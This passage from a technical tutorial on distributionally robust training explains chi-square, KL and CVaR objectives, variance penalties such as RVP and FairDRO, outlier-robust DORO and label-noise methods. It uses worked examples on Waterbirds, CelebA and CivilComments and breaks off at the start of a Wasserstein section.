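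The choice also affects the weights late in training. With a fixed $\lambda$, the weights become equal as the training losses approach zero. For example, if $\lambda=1$ and all the losses are below 0.001, no two weights differ by more than 0.1%. With a fixed radius, $\lambda$ shrinks along with the losses, and the weights stay as unequal as before. But the gradients are still close to zero, so example reweighting, like group DRO, needs early stopping or strong regularisation.

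Duchi and Namkoong consider the choice of divergence and radius an open problem and offer two heuristics. The first divides the data into five parts by target value, holds out a fifth of each part, and selects the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-out part. The natural equivalent in classification is to divide by label, but this would miss the shortcut in Waterbirds, because a rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds correctly.

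Their other heuristic is to tune on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation on which the model does worse than average. In their simulations, this worked well even for rare groups quite unlike that subpopulation. For Waterbirds, a few dozen photographs of waterbirds on land would be enough, though someone would have to suspect the background already to collect them. Another quick check is to look at the training examples with the largest weights. If most of them are mislabelled, the first thing to try is a smaller radius or a larger $\lambda$.

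I found no direct comparison of KL with chi-square or CVaR training on spurious-correlation data, so the choice between the three has to rest mainly on theory. Hu and colleagues found similar tendencies with KL and chi-square, but they tested changes in the proportions of classes and subcategories. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses CVaR training as a baseline on datasets such as Waterbirds and calls it a natural approach without group labels. It doesn't compare CVaR with KL or chi-square, as its other baselines are ERM, group DRO and Learning from Failure.

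## Penalising the variance of the loss

For a small enough chi-square set, the worst-case loss equals the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. This suggests *variance regularisation*, which adds the standard deviation or the variance to the mean loss as a penalty. The penalty can measure variation across the losses of individual examples, which needs no group labels, or across the mean losses of known groups.

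### From the chi-square set to the standard deviation

Let $\bar\ell$ be the mean of the $n$ losses and $s$ their standard deviation, with $s^2=\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2$. Write each weight as $q_i=\frac1n+u_i$. The weights add up to 1, so the changes $u_i$ add up to 0, and the chi-square condition becomes $\sum_iu_i^2\le\rho/n$. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

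$$\sum_iq_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_iu_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\le\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}\sqrt{n s^2}=\bar\ell+\sqrt\rho\,s.$$

The two sides are equal if each change is proportional to the distance of the loss from the mean, which gives the weights

$$q_i=\frac1n\Bigl(1+\sqrt\rho\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\Bigr).$$

These weights form a valid distribution only if none of them is negative. The example with the lowest loss has the smallest weight, so the formula is exact as long as

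$$\rho\le\frac{s^2}{(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})^2}.$$

For a larger radius, $\bar\ell+\sqrt\rho\,s$ is only an upper bound on the worst case, and exceeds it by at most $\rho$ times the range of the losses.

The ten examples from the previous section have a mean loss of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.57. At radius 1, the worst-case loss is 0.29 + 0.57 = 0.86, with a weight of 0.4 on the hard example and 0.067 on each easy one. At radius 9, it is 0.29 + 3 × 0.57 = 2.0, and all the weight is on the hard example. At larger radii, the worst-case loss stays at 2.0, but the value given by the formula keeps rising, reaching 2.57 at radius 16.

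The formula stops being exact at a smaller radius when the losses vary more. Suppose every Waterbirds photograph has the loss of its group in the group DRO example (0.1, 0.4, 1.5 or 0.3). The formula is then exact up to a radius of 5.8. At a radius of 84.6, which is needed to cover waterbirds on land, it gives 1.76, although no photograph has a loss above 1.5.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove a similar expansion for other smooth divergences as the radius shrinks to zero. For a KL set, the expansion is $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$. This approximation can be inaccurate even at a moderate radius when the losses are skewed. For the ten examples and a KL radius of 0.36, it gives a worst-case loss of 0.77, while the true value is 0.91.

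### Why the robust form is easier to train

One problem with minimising $\bar\ell+\lambda s$ directly is that the standard deviation need not be convex, even if every loss is. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with the loss $|\theta-x|$ and the data points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The standard deviation of the five losses is 0.71 at $\theta=-0.25$ and at $\theta=0.25$, but 0.75 halfway between them. With $\lambda$ above about 1.2, the objective is also higher at the midpoint than at those two points. Gradient descent on a non-convex objective can end in a local minimum that isn't the best one. The worst-case loss over a chi-square set is convex if the individual losses are, because it is a maximum of convex functions.

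The other problem is that the penalty also counts unusually low losses as variation. The gradient of $\bar\ell+\lambda s$ gives each example the weight derived above, with $\lambda$ in place of $\sqrt\rho$. If $\lambda$ is large, examples with very low losses get negative weights, and training pushes their losses up. For the ten examples with $\lambda=4$, raising all nine easy losses from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the penalised objective from 2.57 to 2.54, although the hard example's loss is unchanged. The robust objective stays at 2.0. Its weights are never negative, so raising an example's loss can never lower the objective.

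A neural network's objective is already non-convex, so only the second advantage fully carries over to deep learning. The robust form also requires finding the worst-case weights, but this takes little more than sorting the losses when all of them are available.

### What the guarantee covers

Duchi and Namkoong's main guarantee is about overfitting. Some models look better on a finite sample than they are, and the average loss is a less reliable estimate for a model whose losses vary a lot. Penalising this variance makes training less likely to select a model that did well by chance.

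For a linear model with losses between 0 and $M$, let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss and $\sigma(\theta)$ the standard deviation of the loss, both under the distribution that produced the training data. With high probability, the robust solution $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta)\le\min_\theta\bigl\{R(\theta)+2\sqrt\rho\,\sigma(\theta)\bigr\}+5.5\,M\rho .$$

The radius has to be of order $(d\log n)/n$ for a model with $d$ parameters, so it shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows. If some model has both low expected loss and low variance, the robust solution approaches that model's performance faster than the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

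This bound gives no guarantee under a shift between groups. With 4,795 training examples, the smallest radius it allows is about 0.009. Within that radius, a distribution can raise the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to at most 2.2%. Kuhn and colleagues explain that as the amount of data grows and the radius shrinks, DRO eventually reduces to ordinary loss minimisation under the true distribution. If that distribution puts 95% of waterbirds on water, the shortcut still helps reduce the average loss.

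The experiments in the same paper show more protection for rare cases, but at much larger radii. One task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme cuts a protein fragment. The rare class was the fragments it does cut, which made up 1,360 of the 6,590 cases. At a radius of about 0.03, the test error of logistic regression on this class fell from 18.8% to 17.0%. At about 3.4, it fell to 14.7%, while the error on the common class rose only from 3.2% to 3.3%. A radius of 3.85 would cover the rare class completely.

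On Reuters news articles, recall for economics articles rose from 67.6% to 76.8% at a radius of about 2.5, while precision fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. At a radius of 25, recall was 79.7%, but precision dropped to 74.8%.

In both tasks, classification improved even though the average logistic loss rose, and Duchi and Namkoong could not explain this for the HIV data. The rare groups were labelled classes, so a developer could have given them more weight directly. The paper compares the method with ERM and standard penalties but not with class weights. Neither experiment involves a spurious attribute.

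### What example-level variance can see

The variance of the losses has two parts. If group $g$ has a share $p_g$ of the data, an average loss $L_g$ and a variance $s_g^2$ among its own losses, then

$$s^2=\sum_gp_g(L_g-\bar\ell)^2+\sum_gp_gs_g^2 .$$

Only the first part measures differences between groups, and a small group contributes little to it. With the four Waterbirds losses used above, the first part is 0.030. If the model gave the true label a probability of 0.01 on 35 of the 3,498 landbirds on land, the largest group, those photographs would add 0.14 to the total variance. The penalty would then do more to reduce the losses on those photographs than to reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut. It helps with a spurious correlation only if the shortcut causes many of the largest losses.

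Extra information about the examples can make the penalty more specific. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017) averages the variance only within sets of examples that share a label and an identifier, such as several photographs of the same bird. The bird is the same throughout a set, so the variation comes from things like background and lighting. This method needs no background labels, but it needs multiple views of the same object against different backgrounds.

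### Variance between groups

If group labels are available, the penalty can apply to the $m$ group losses instead. Krueger and colleagues introduced this idea as V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, replaced the variance with the standard deviation and called the result RVP. With $\bar L$ for the unweighted average of the group losses, the two objectives are

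$$\text{V-REx: }\bar L+\beta\,\frac1m\sum_g(L_g-\bar L)^2,\qquad \text{RVP: }\bar L+\lambda\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_g(L_g-\bar L)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

Coefficients from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) uses the sum of the group losses as the first term of V-REx, which makes the same coefficient $m$ times weaker.

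The derivation for single examples also applies to groups. RVP is the worst-case loss over a chi-square set of group weights with radius $\rho=\lambda^2$, provided the set can include negative weights. The table gives the worst-case weights for the four groups with losses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.3.

| Group | RVP, $\lambda=1$ | RVP, $\lambda=3$ | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0 |
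| Landbirds on water | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.67 | 1.52 | 1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0 |

With a moderate $\lambda$, RVP is a softer version of group DRO in which every group's loss still contributes to the objective, but with a large $\lambda$ the objective falls when the model gets worse on its best groups. For example, at $\lambda=3$, raising the loss of landbirds on land from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the objective from 2.21 to 2.15.

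V-REx gives group $g$ the weight $\frac1m\bigl(1+2\beta(L_g-\bar L)\bigr)$, which depends on the absolute differences between the losses. As all the losses approach zero, these weights become equal while RVP's stay as unequal as before, but vanishing training loss is a problem for both methods.

This kind of equivalence can also hold for penalties other than variance. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proves that minimising the average loss plus a different penalty is the same as minimising a worst-case loss over reweightings, minus a quadratic term that grows with distance from the training distribution.

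### When negative weights help

Negative weights are useful if every training group contains the same shortcut to a different degree. In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the model must tell low digits from high ones, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Suppose the colour disagrees with the label in 10% of one training group and 20% of another. Every ordinary mixture of the two has between 10% and 20% disagreement, so colour remains useful throughout the group DRO set. Weights of −3 and 4 give a disagreement of −3 × 10% + 4 × 20% = 50%, which makes colour useless. RVP reaches these weights at $\lambda=7$.

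In Xie and colleagues' experiments on this dataset, models trained with V-REx and RVP learned to use the digit, while those trained with ERM and group DRO did not. A further test showed that equal group losses don't ensure that a model uses the digit. A model trained to have the same prescribed loss in both groups, without otherwise minimising the loss, ignored the digit and relied on colour.

Groups defined by label and attribute don't need this extrapolation, since an equal mixture of the four Waterbirds groups already removes the correlation. Negative weights also don't fix every bad partition. In Zhou and colleagues' example with two badly chosen groups, the correlation is the same whatever the weights, including negative ones.

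RVP's gains were small on more realistic images. Xie and colleagues trained on three of four domains and measured the lowest accuracy on any of the four, repeating this for each choice of three. On PACS, which contains pictures in four styles such as photographs and sketches, RVP averaged 87.0%, group DRO 86.7% and ERM 86.2%. On VLCS, which combines four photo collections, the averages were 73.1%, 72.6% and 72.9%, in the same order. The standard deviation between runs on PACS was 0.6 to 3.3 points. All the accuracy figures are optimistic because they are the best test accuracy reached at any time during training.

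These runs used $\lambda=1.96/\sqrt3=1.13$, from a formula that treats the three training domains as a random sample of all possible domains. The formula is not justified in this way for Waterbirds, because its four groups are not sampled from a larger population. Raising $\lambda$ to a very large value, 100, lowered RVP's average on PACS to 83.5%.

### Variance within each class

A penalty across all groups also punishes differences that have nothing to do with the spurious attribute. If waterbirds are simply harder to recognise than landbirds, their losses will differ even with identical backgrounds. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, therefore compare only groups with the same label. For $k$ classes, their method, FairDRO, minimises

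$$\frac1k\sum_y\bigl(\bar L_y+\sqrt\rho\,s_y\bigr),$$

where $\bar L_y$ and $s_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group losses within class $y$. The aim is equal accuracy across attribute values within each class.

FairDRO computes the weights from each group's error rate after every epoch, then trains the network on the weighted cross-entropy. With two attribute values, the weights are $\frac12(1\pm\sqrt\rho)$ however small the difference in error rates, so they can switch whenever the other group becomes the one with the higher error rate. Jung and colleagues observed these oscillations and damped them by moving the weights only part of the way to their new values, in steps that shrink during training. Penalising the standard deviation of the cross-entropy directly was less reliable because training diverged on CivilComments.

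They also measured worst-group accuracy on four datasets: Adult (predicting income), COMPAS (reoffending), UTKFace (age from photographs) and CivilComments with groups based on ethnicity. All the methods in the table, including ERM, gave the groups equal influence to begin with. The last column is the largest accuracy gap between groups of the same class, averaged over classes and datasets.

| Objective | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments | Average gap |
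|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced ERM | 76.9% | 50.8% | 61.0% | 61.3% | 13.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 57.6% | 61.0% | 69.7% | 10.9 |
| Chi-square set over all groups, negative weights allowed | 77.5% | 55.9% | 45.8% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
| Group DRO within each class | 77.7% | 53.6% | 63.8% | 71.5% | 9.0 |
| Chi-square set within each class, no negative weights | 77.4% | 53.9% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 8.5 |
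| FairDRO | 75.6% | 53.9% | 65.8% | 62.9% | 7.1 |

FairDRO had the smallest average gap, but its worst-group accuracy was lower than group DRO's on every dataset except UTKFace. Allowing negative weights within each class reduced the average gap from 8.5 to 7.1 points, but it did not raise worst-group accuracy on any dataset and lowered it by 4.4 points on CivilComments. This is expected, since the objective can improve by making the better groups worse.

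The comparison somewhat favours the gap, because Jung and colleagues chose each method's settings for the smallest gap among models that kept at least 95% of ERM's accuracy. Tuning for worst-group accuracy could change the methods' ranking. The models (logistic regression, ResNet18 and BERT) were also small by current standards.

These results favour group DRO when the goal is worst-group accuracy and the groups combine label and attribute. If the losses differ mainly between classes, as they may on UTKFace, it is worth trying a chi-square uncertainty set within each class, without negative weights. Negative weights make sense if equal accuracy across groups is itself a requirement, or if every training group contains the shortcut and the groups differ only in its strength.

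## Tail risk, outliers and mislabelled examples

CVaR, KL and chi-square training all give extra weight to examples with high losses. Some of these examples show a real weakness in the model, such as waterbirds on land that it takes for landbirds. Others have high losses only because their labels are wrong, and the loss alone doesn't show which examples should get extra weight. Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, contrast classical robust statistics, which plays down difficult examples as outliers, with work on fairness and worst cases, which emphasises them.

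### Tail losses on new data

Duchi and Namkoong tested whether chi-square training helps with a rare subpopulation when the training data has no group labels. They replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typed ones, then trained a linear classifier on features from a small network. Their radius of 50 (for a divergence defined with a factor of ½) is just large enough to cover any 1% of the training examples. The table gives test errors on typed digits, with ERM first and chi-square training second.

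| Typed share of training data | All typed digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% / 16.8% | 30.1% / 26.0% | 35.6% / 38.4% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% / 10.4% | 22.0% / 17.0% | 21.1% / 14.3% |
| 1% | 6.0% / 5.2% | 10.7% / 5.8% | 8.0% / 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% / 0.6% | 3.4% / 0.6% | 1.8% / 0.4% |

Robust training reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points. The gains were largest on hard digits such as 9, but the error on 6 increased when the training data contained no typed digits.

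Duchi and Namkoong measured tail losses by predicting violent crime rates for 2,118 communities from 122 attributes. Over 50 random splits into training and test data, the largest test loss was much smaller with chi-square robust training than with ordinary regularised regression. The median loss was similar or slightly higher, and it rose slowly as the radius of the uncertainty set grew. In another experiment, with 120 dog breeds, they counted an answer as correct if the true breed was among the model's top five guesses. Accuracy rose from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. They suspect that part of this gain is a regularisation effect, since a method that only gave hard breeds more weight should not have improved the average so much.

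The benefit of CVaR training can also be very small. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* reports a test of linear models trained on house prices in eastern California and evaluated in the west. Compared with ERM, CVaR training lowered the mean error over the worst 2% of houses from $277,000 to $272,000, but raised the mean error over all houses from $127,000 to $130,000.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* measures the CVaR of the 0-1 loss on test data. A deterministic classifier can lower this only by making fewer errors overall, so the method trains 50 to 100 networks and picks one at random for each prediction. For small tail fractions, its CVaR was well below ERM's. However, accuracy on majority examples fell, and training took three to six times as long as ERM even with only 30 networks. Because the network is picked at random, someone refused a credit card could also keep applying until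 a different network approved the application.

These experiments support the claim that training on hard examples can lower tail losses on new data, but they provide little evidence about worst-group accuracy under a shortcut. *Boosted CVaR Classification* includes tests on CelebA, where gender is the spurious attribute, but it measures CVaR there instead of worst-group accuracy.

### A lower tail loss with a worse worst group

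If a group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its average loss can't exceed the CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. A low enough CVaR therefore guarantees a low average loss on the group. But a model with a lower CVaR than another may still have a higher loss on the group, because the worst examples can come from outside it.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of birds on land, and 20 of the landbirds are mislabelled as "waterbird". The table shows the probability each model assigns to the recorded label, with the loss in brackets.

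| Photographs | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds, correct label | 930 | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.80 (0.22) |
| Landbirds, wrong label | 20 | 0.01 (4.61) | 0.20 (1.61) |
| Waterbirds, correct label | 50 | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.40 (0.92) |

Model B has the lower CVaR, at 1.61 against 4.61 over the worst 2% and 1.19 against 1.91 over the worst 5%. Yet it gets every waterbird wrong, while model A gets every bird right. B's CVaR is lower only because B is less confident about landbirds, so it has smaller losses on the 20 wrong labels. With those labels corrected, the CVaR over the worst 5% is 0.11 for A and 0.92 for B.

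*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* notes that three species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are landbirds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with corrected labels and 90.6% with the original ones, a larger difference than many papers report between competing methods.

Wrong labels also put examples in the wrong groups. If a developer forms groups from recorded labels, a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" counts as a waterbird on land. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random would move about 350 landbirds into that group and leave about 50 of its 56 real members. Only about one in eight photographs in the group would then be correctly labelled, so even group DRO would be training mostly on errors.

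### DORO: discarding the highest losses

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, traced the poor results of CVaR and chi-square training to outliers. They first tested both methods on the reoffending dataset COMPAS, using 5,049 training examples. Both had lower test accuracy than ERM, on average and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. Their training losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was evidently working.

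Next, Zhai and colleagues trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, CVaR and chi-square training became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set made both methods unstable again but barely affected ERM. The removal step is crude, since it may also have deleted difficult examples with correct labels. The label flips are clearer evidence because they changed only the labels.

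DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. For each batch of $n$ examples, it does the following:

1. Compute the losses and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Discard the largest $k=\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor$ losses.
3. Compute the CVaR or chi-square worst case over the remaining $n-k$ losses.
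4. Take a gradient step on that worst case.

For CVaR, with $\alpha(n-k)$ a whole number, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha(n-k)}\sum_{i=k+1}^{k+\alpha(n-k)}\ell_{(i)} .$$

Discarded examples can return in later batches if their losses fall. In the example with two models, discarding 2% of the photographs would remove exactly the 20 mislabelled ones and put model A ahead. Because the second step rounds down, DORO discards nothing from a batch of fewer than $1/\epsilon$ examples. With $\epsilon=0.005$ the minimum is 200, so a batch of 128 would give ordinary CVaR training.

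The developer has to choose $\epsilon$, and the theory requires it to be at least the true outlier rate. Zhai and colleagues searched over a grid and kept the value with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as $\epsilon$ increased, peaking at 0.005. They conjecture that this value is close to the dataset's real noise level.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The groups overlap, and CelebA and CivilComments have 16 each, so the CelebA figures aren't comparable with those for the usual four groups.

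| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% (69.3%) | 53.9% (95.0%) | 64.6% (92.0%) |
| CVaR | 68.2% (68.5%) | 66.4% (82.8%) | 63.9% (89.1%) |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% (69.4%) | 72.2% (92.9%) | 68.0% (90.5%) |
| Chi-square | 67.3% (67.9%) | 67.8% (83.9%) | 65.6% (90.1%) |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2% (69.6%) | 68.3% (82.2%) | 67.2% (90.1%) |

DORO's most convincing gain is for CVaR on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points and average accuracy by 10. It also made training steadier, reducing the standard deviation of average accuracy between epochs from 11.5 to 4.0 points. For chi-square on CelebA and both methods on CivilComments, the gains in worst-group accuracy are within the confidence intervals. DORO also had an extra parameter to tune.

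All these results depend on group labels in the validation set. Zhai and colleagues also tried selecting models by the lowest CVaR, with and without discarding, and found neither satisfactory. This is the most direct evidence here that tail loss is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy.

### When the discarded examples are the minority

A model that relies on the background has its highest losses on minority photographs, so DORO discards these first. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. Discarding 0.5% of all photographs could remove up to 43% of this group, and discarding 1% could remove up to 86%. On CelebA, the best discard fraction was 0.5%, or about 814 images, and there are only 1,387 images of blond men.

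The guarantee for DORO doesn't rule this out. Let $\sigma^2$ bound the average squared loss on clean data, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the smallest group. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of

$$3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the DORO objective over the whole training distribution. For waterbirds on land and $\epsilon=0.005$, the second term is about $18\sigma$. But no group with share $\alpha$ can have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, which is $9\sigma$ here, whatever the training method. The guarantee adds something only if $\epsilon$ is below about $\alpha/9$, or 0.13% for this group.

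DORO nevertheless helped on CelebA, so the examples it discarded can't all have been the ones that mattered for worst-group accuracy. One possible reason is that CVaR training quickly lowers the losses of a coherent group, since learning to classify one blond man helps the model classify others, whereas it has to memorise wrong labels one by one.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a more optimistic result and explains it similarly. It trains an ensemble with extra weight on high-loss examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With 10% or 20% of the labels flipped, this still did better than giving extra weight to random examples or using no DRO. The paper's explanation is that the losses of mislabelled examples fluctuate during training, while those of underrepresented groups stay high. The experiment has no groups defined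 by a spurious attribute, so it doesn't show whether this difference is large enough to protect a group of 56 photographs.

### Signals other than the loss

Methods that select training examples by a model's errors can also give extra weight to mislabelled examples. *Just Train Twice* trains one model, then trains another with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels creates about 480 wrong labels, twice the number of photographs with a mismatched background (240), so mislabelled examples can easily make up most of the extra copies.

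Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, select examples by the entropy of the model's prediction rather than by its loss. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, regardless of the recorded label. If a model is 99% sure that a photograph shows a landbird, the entropy is 0.06 whether the label is right or wrong. The loss, however, is 4.61 if the label is wrong. A photograph with a misleading background may leave the model undecided, and at 50% the entropy is 0.69. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the whole dataset, but no more common among high-entropy examples.

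Selecting examples by the entropy of a first model's predictions fails if the model is confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, because the entropy is then as low as for an ordinary landbird. END therefore trains the first model with a bounded loss that limits the effect of wrong labels, a penalty on confident predictions, and averaging over several versions of the network. It then adds copies of the high-entropy examples to the training set and trains a second model with ERM. With 30% label noise on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the selected examples came from minority groups, compared with 5% of the whole training set.

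Newer work uses distances between photographs. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) corrects labels using nearby examples before retraining the last layer. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, introduce a method called POTER, which needs a validation set with clean labels and known groups. It works in three steps:

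1. Build a reference set from the validation photographs, mainly from the minority groups.
2. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to transport the training distribution to the reference set, where the cost is the squared distance between image features. This gives each training example a score $f_i$, which is low if giving the example more weight would bring the two distributions closer.
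3. Train once with ERM, using weights proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal.

A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird is compared with real waterbirds on land. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets little weight, however high its loss is. On Waterbirds without added noise, the average weights in the two minority groups were 6.3 and 10.2 times the uniform weight.

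The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after random label flips in the training data.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% | Oh and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | Oh and colleagues |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | Oh and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% | Jo and colleagues |
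| Nearest-neighbour correction | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | Jo and colleagues |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | Jo and colleagues |

Group DRO lost 38 points at 30% noise and ended below the ERM result from the other paper, though the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ. END and POTER were much more stable.

Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only within the minority groups. As the share of flipped labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, nearest-neighbour correction fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds, probably because most neighbours in the affected groups then had wrong labels too. POTER still reached 78.3% at 60%. But POTER has the considerable advantage of a clean validation set, and the main comparison under noise omits the simple alternative of retraining the last layer on that set.

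### Contamination in future data

DORO and POTER deal with bad examples in the training data. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* addresses a different problem, in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the *future* data may come from an unknown distribution. (A credal set is a set of plausible probability distributions, much like an ambiguity set.) Without limits, the unknown part could contain inputs with infinite loss, so the method restricts it to a "bulk" region where most of the training data lie. Adding this contamination layer to group DRO gives the objective

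$$(1-\varepsilon)\max_gL_g+\varepsilon\max_{z\in\text{bulk}}\ell(\theta;z),$$

with the group losses $L_g$ also computed within the bulk. If the worst group's loss is 1.5, the largest single loss is 4.61 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the objective is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 1.81.

The method had the highest worst-group accuracy in a test on CivilComments with 16 identity groups, using a linear classifier on simple word features.

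| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2% | 89.1% |
| CVaR | 23.0% | 83.5% |
| Chi-square | 24.7% | 79.8% |
| Group DRO | 45.6% | 77.0% |
| Group DRO with contamination layer | 51.6% | 82.8% |

Compared with ERM, the full method raised worst-group accuracy by 49.4 points and lowered mean accuracy by 6.3 points. Most of the worst-group gain comes from the group labels, since plain group DRO gained 43.4 points. The contamination layer added another 6.0 points on the worst group and recovered 5.8 points of mean accuracy. Filtering the training data to the bulk region alone did not help. Even the best worst-group accuracy is barely above 50%, so the experiment is more useful for comparing objectives than for estimating what a modern language model could reach.

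The layer does not protect against wrong training labels. The bulk region depends only on the inputs, so a mislabelled comment with ordinary wording stays inside it and may well have the largest loss. A developer who suspects label errors should deal with them before adding this term.

### Checking the tail of a trained model

Average and worst-group accuracy don't show what is in the tail, but a developer can find out fairly quickly:

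1. **Plot the test losses from largest to smallest.** A steep drop after the first one or two per cent points to a small set of unusual examples, which may be wrong labels or a small group on which the model fails.
2. **Compute CVaR at two or three levels, overall and within each group.** Levels of 1%, 5% and 20% are a reasonable start, with at least one close to the share of the smallest group. Within a small group, only the larger fractions are reliable: the worst 10% of the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set is 64 photographs, but the worst 1% is only six.
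3. **Count how many tail examples come from each group.** If waterbirds on land are 1% of the data but 40% of the tail, the shortcut is a likely cause. If the tail has roughly the same mix of groups as the whole dataset, wrong labels or poor photographs are more likely.
4. **Look at the 100 or so training examples with the most weight.** It is better to add up the weights over several epochs, since a single epoch may give a misleading picture if the losses fluctuate. For each example, record whether the label is right and which group the example really belongs to.

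If most of these examples belong to a minority group and have correct labels, the robust objective is working as intended, and discarding high losses would be harmful. If many labels are wrong, correcting them is safer than discarding examples. Suppose 40 of the 100 most heavily weighted Waterbirds photographs have wrong labels. Removing them by discarding high losses would require an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.8%, which is two thirds of the share of photographs that show waterbirds on land.

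## Wasserstein sets: allowing the inputs to change

The ambiguity sets described so far only reweight examples or groups, so they contain no new inputs. If the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set were all ducks, none of these sets would include a gull on land. A *Wasserstein set* allows new inputs. It contains every distribution reachable by moving the training examples in input space, as long as the average cost of the moves stays within the radius.

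### The cost of moving examples

Let $c(z',z)$ be the cost of turning an example $z=(x,y)$ into $z'=(x',y')$. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much weight moves from each place in a distribution $P$ to each place in a distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\bigl[c(z',z)\bigr].$$

The Wasserstein set of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ whose Wasserstein distance from the training data is at most $\rho$. If this distance is based on how far examples move, the radius limits the average movement across all examples. With ten examples and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case distribution may shift every example by 0.1, or shift one example by 1 and leave the others unchanged.

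The transport cost must also include a cost for changing a label. When only the inputs should change, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make this cost infinite, which fixes every label. Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine*, set it to a finite value $\kappa$, which guards against labelling errors by letting the worst case flip up to a share $\rho/\kappa$ of the labels. Fixed labels suit groups that each contain only one label.

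### The dual

The worst case is a maximum over infinitely many distributions. Its dual needs only one number, $\lambda$, and a separate search for each example. With fixed labels and $\hat P$ for the training data, it is

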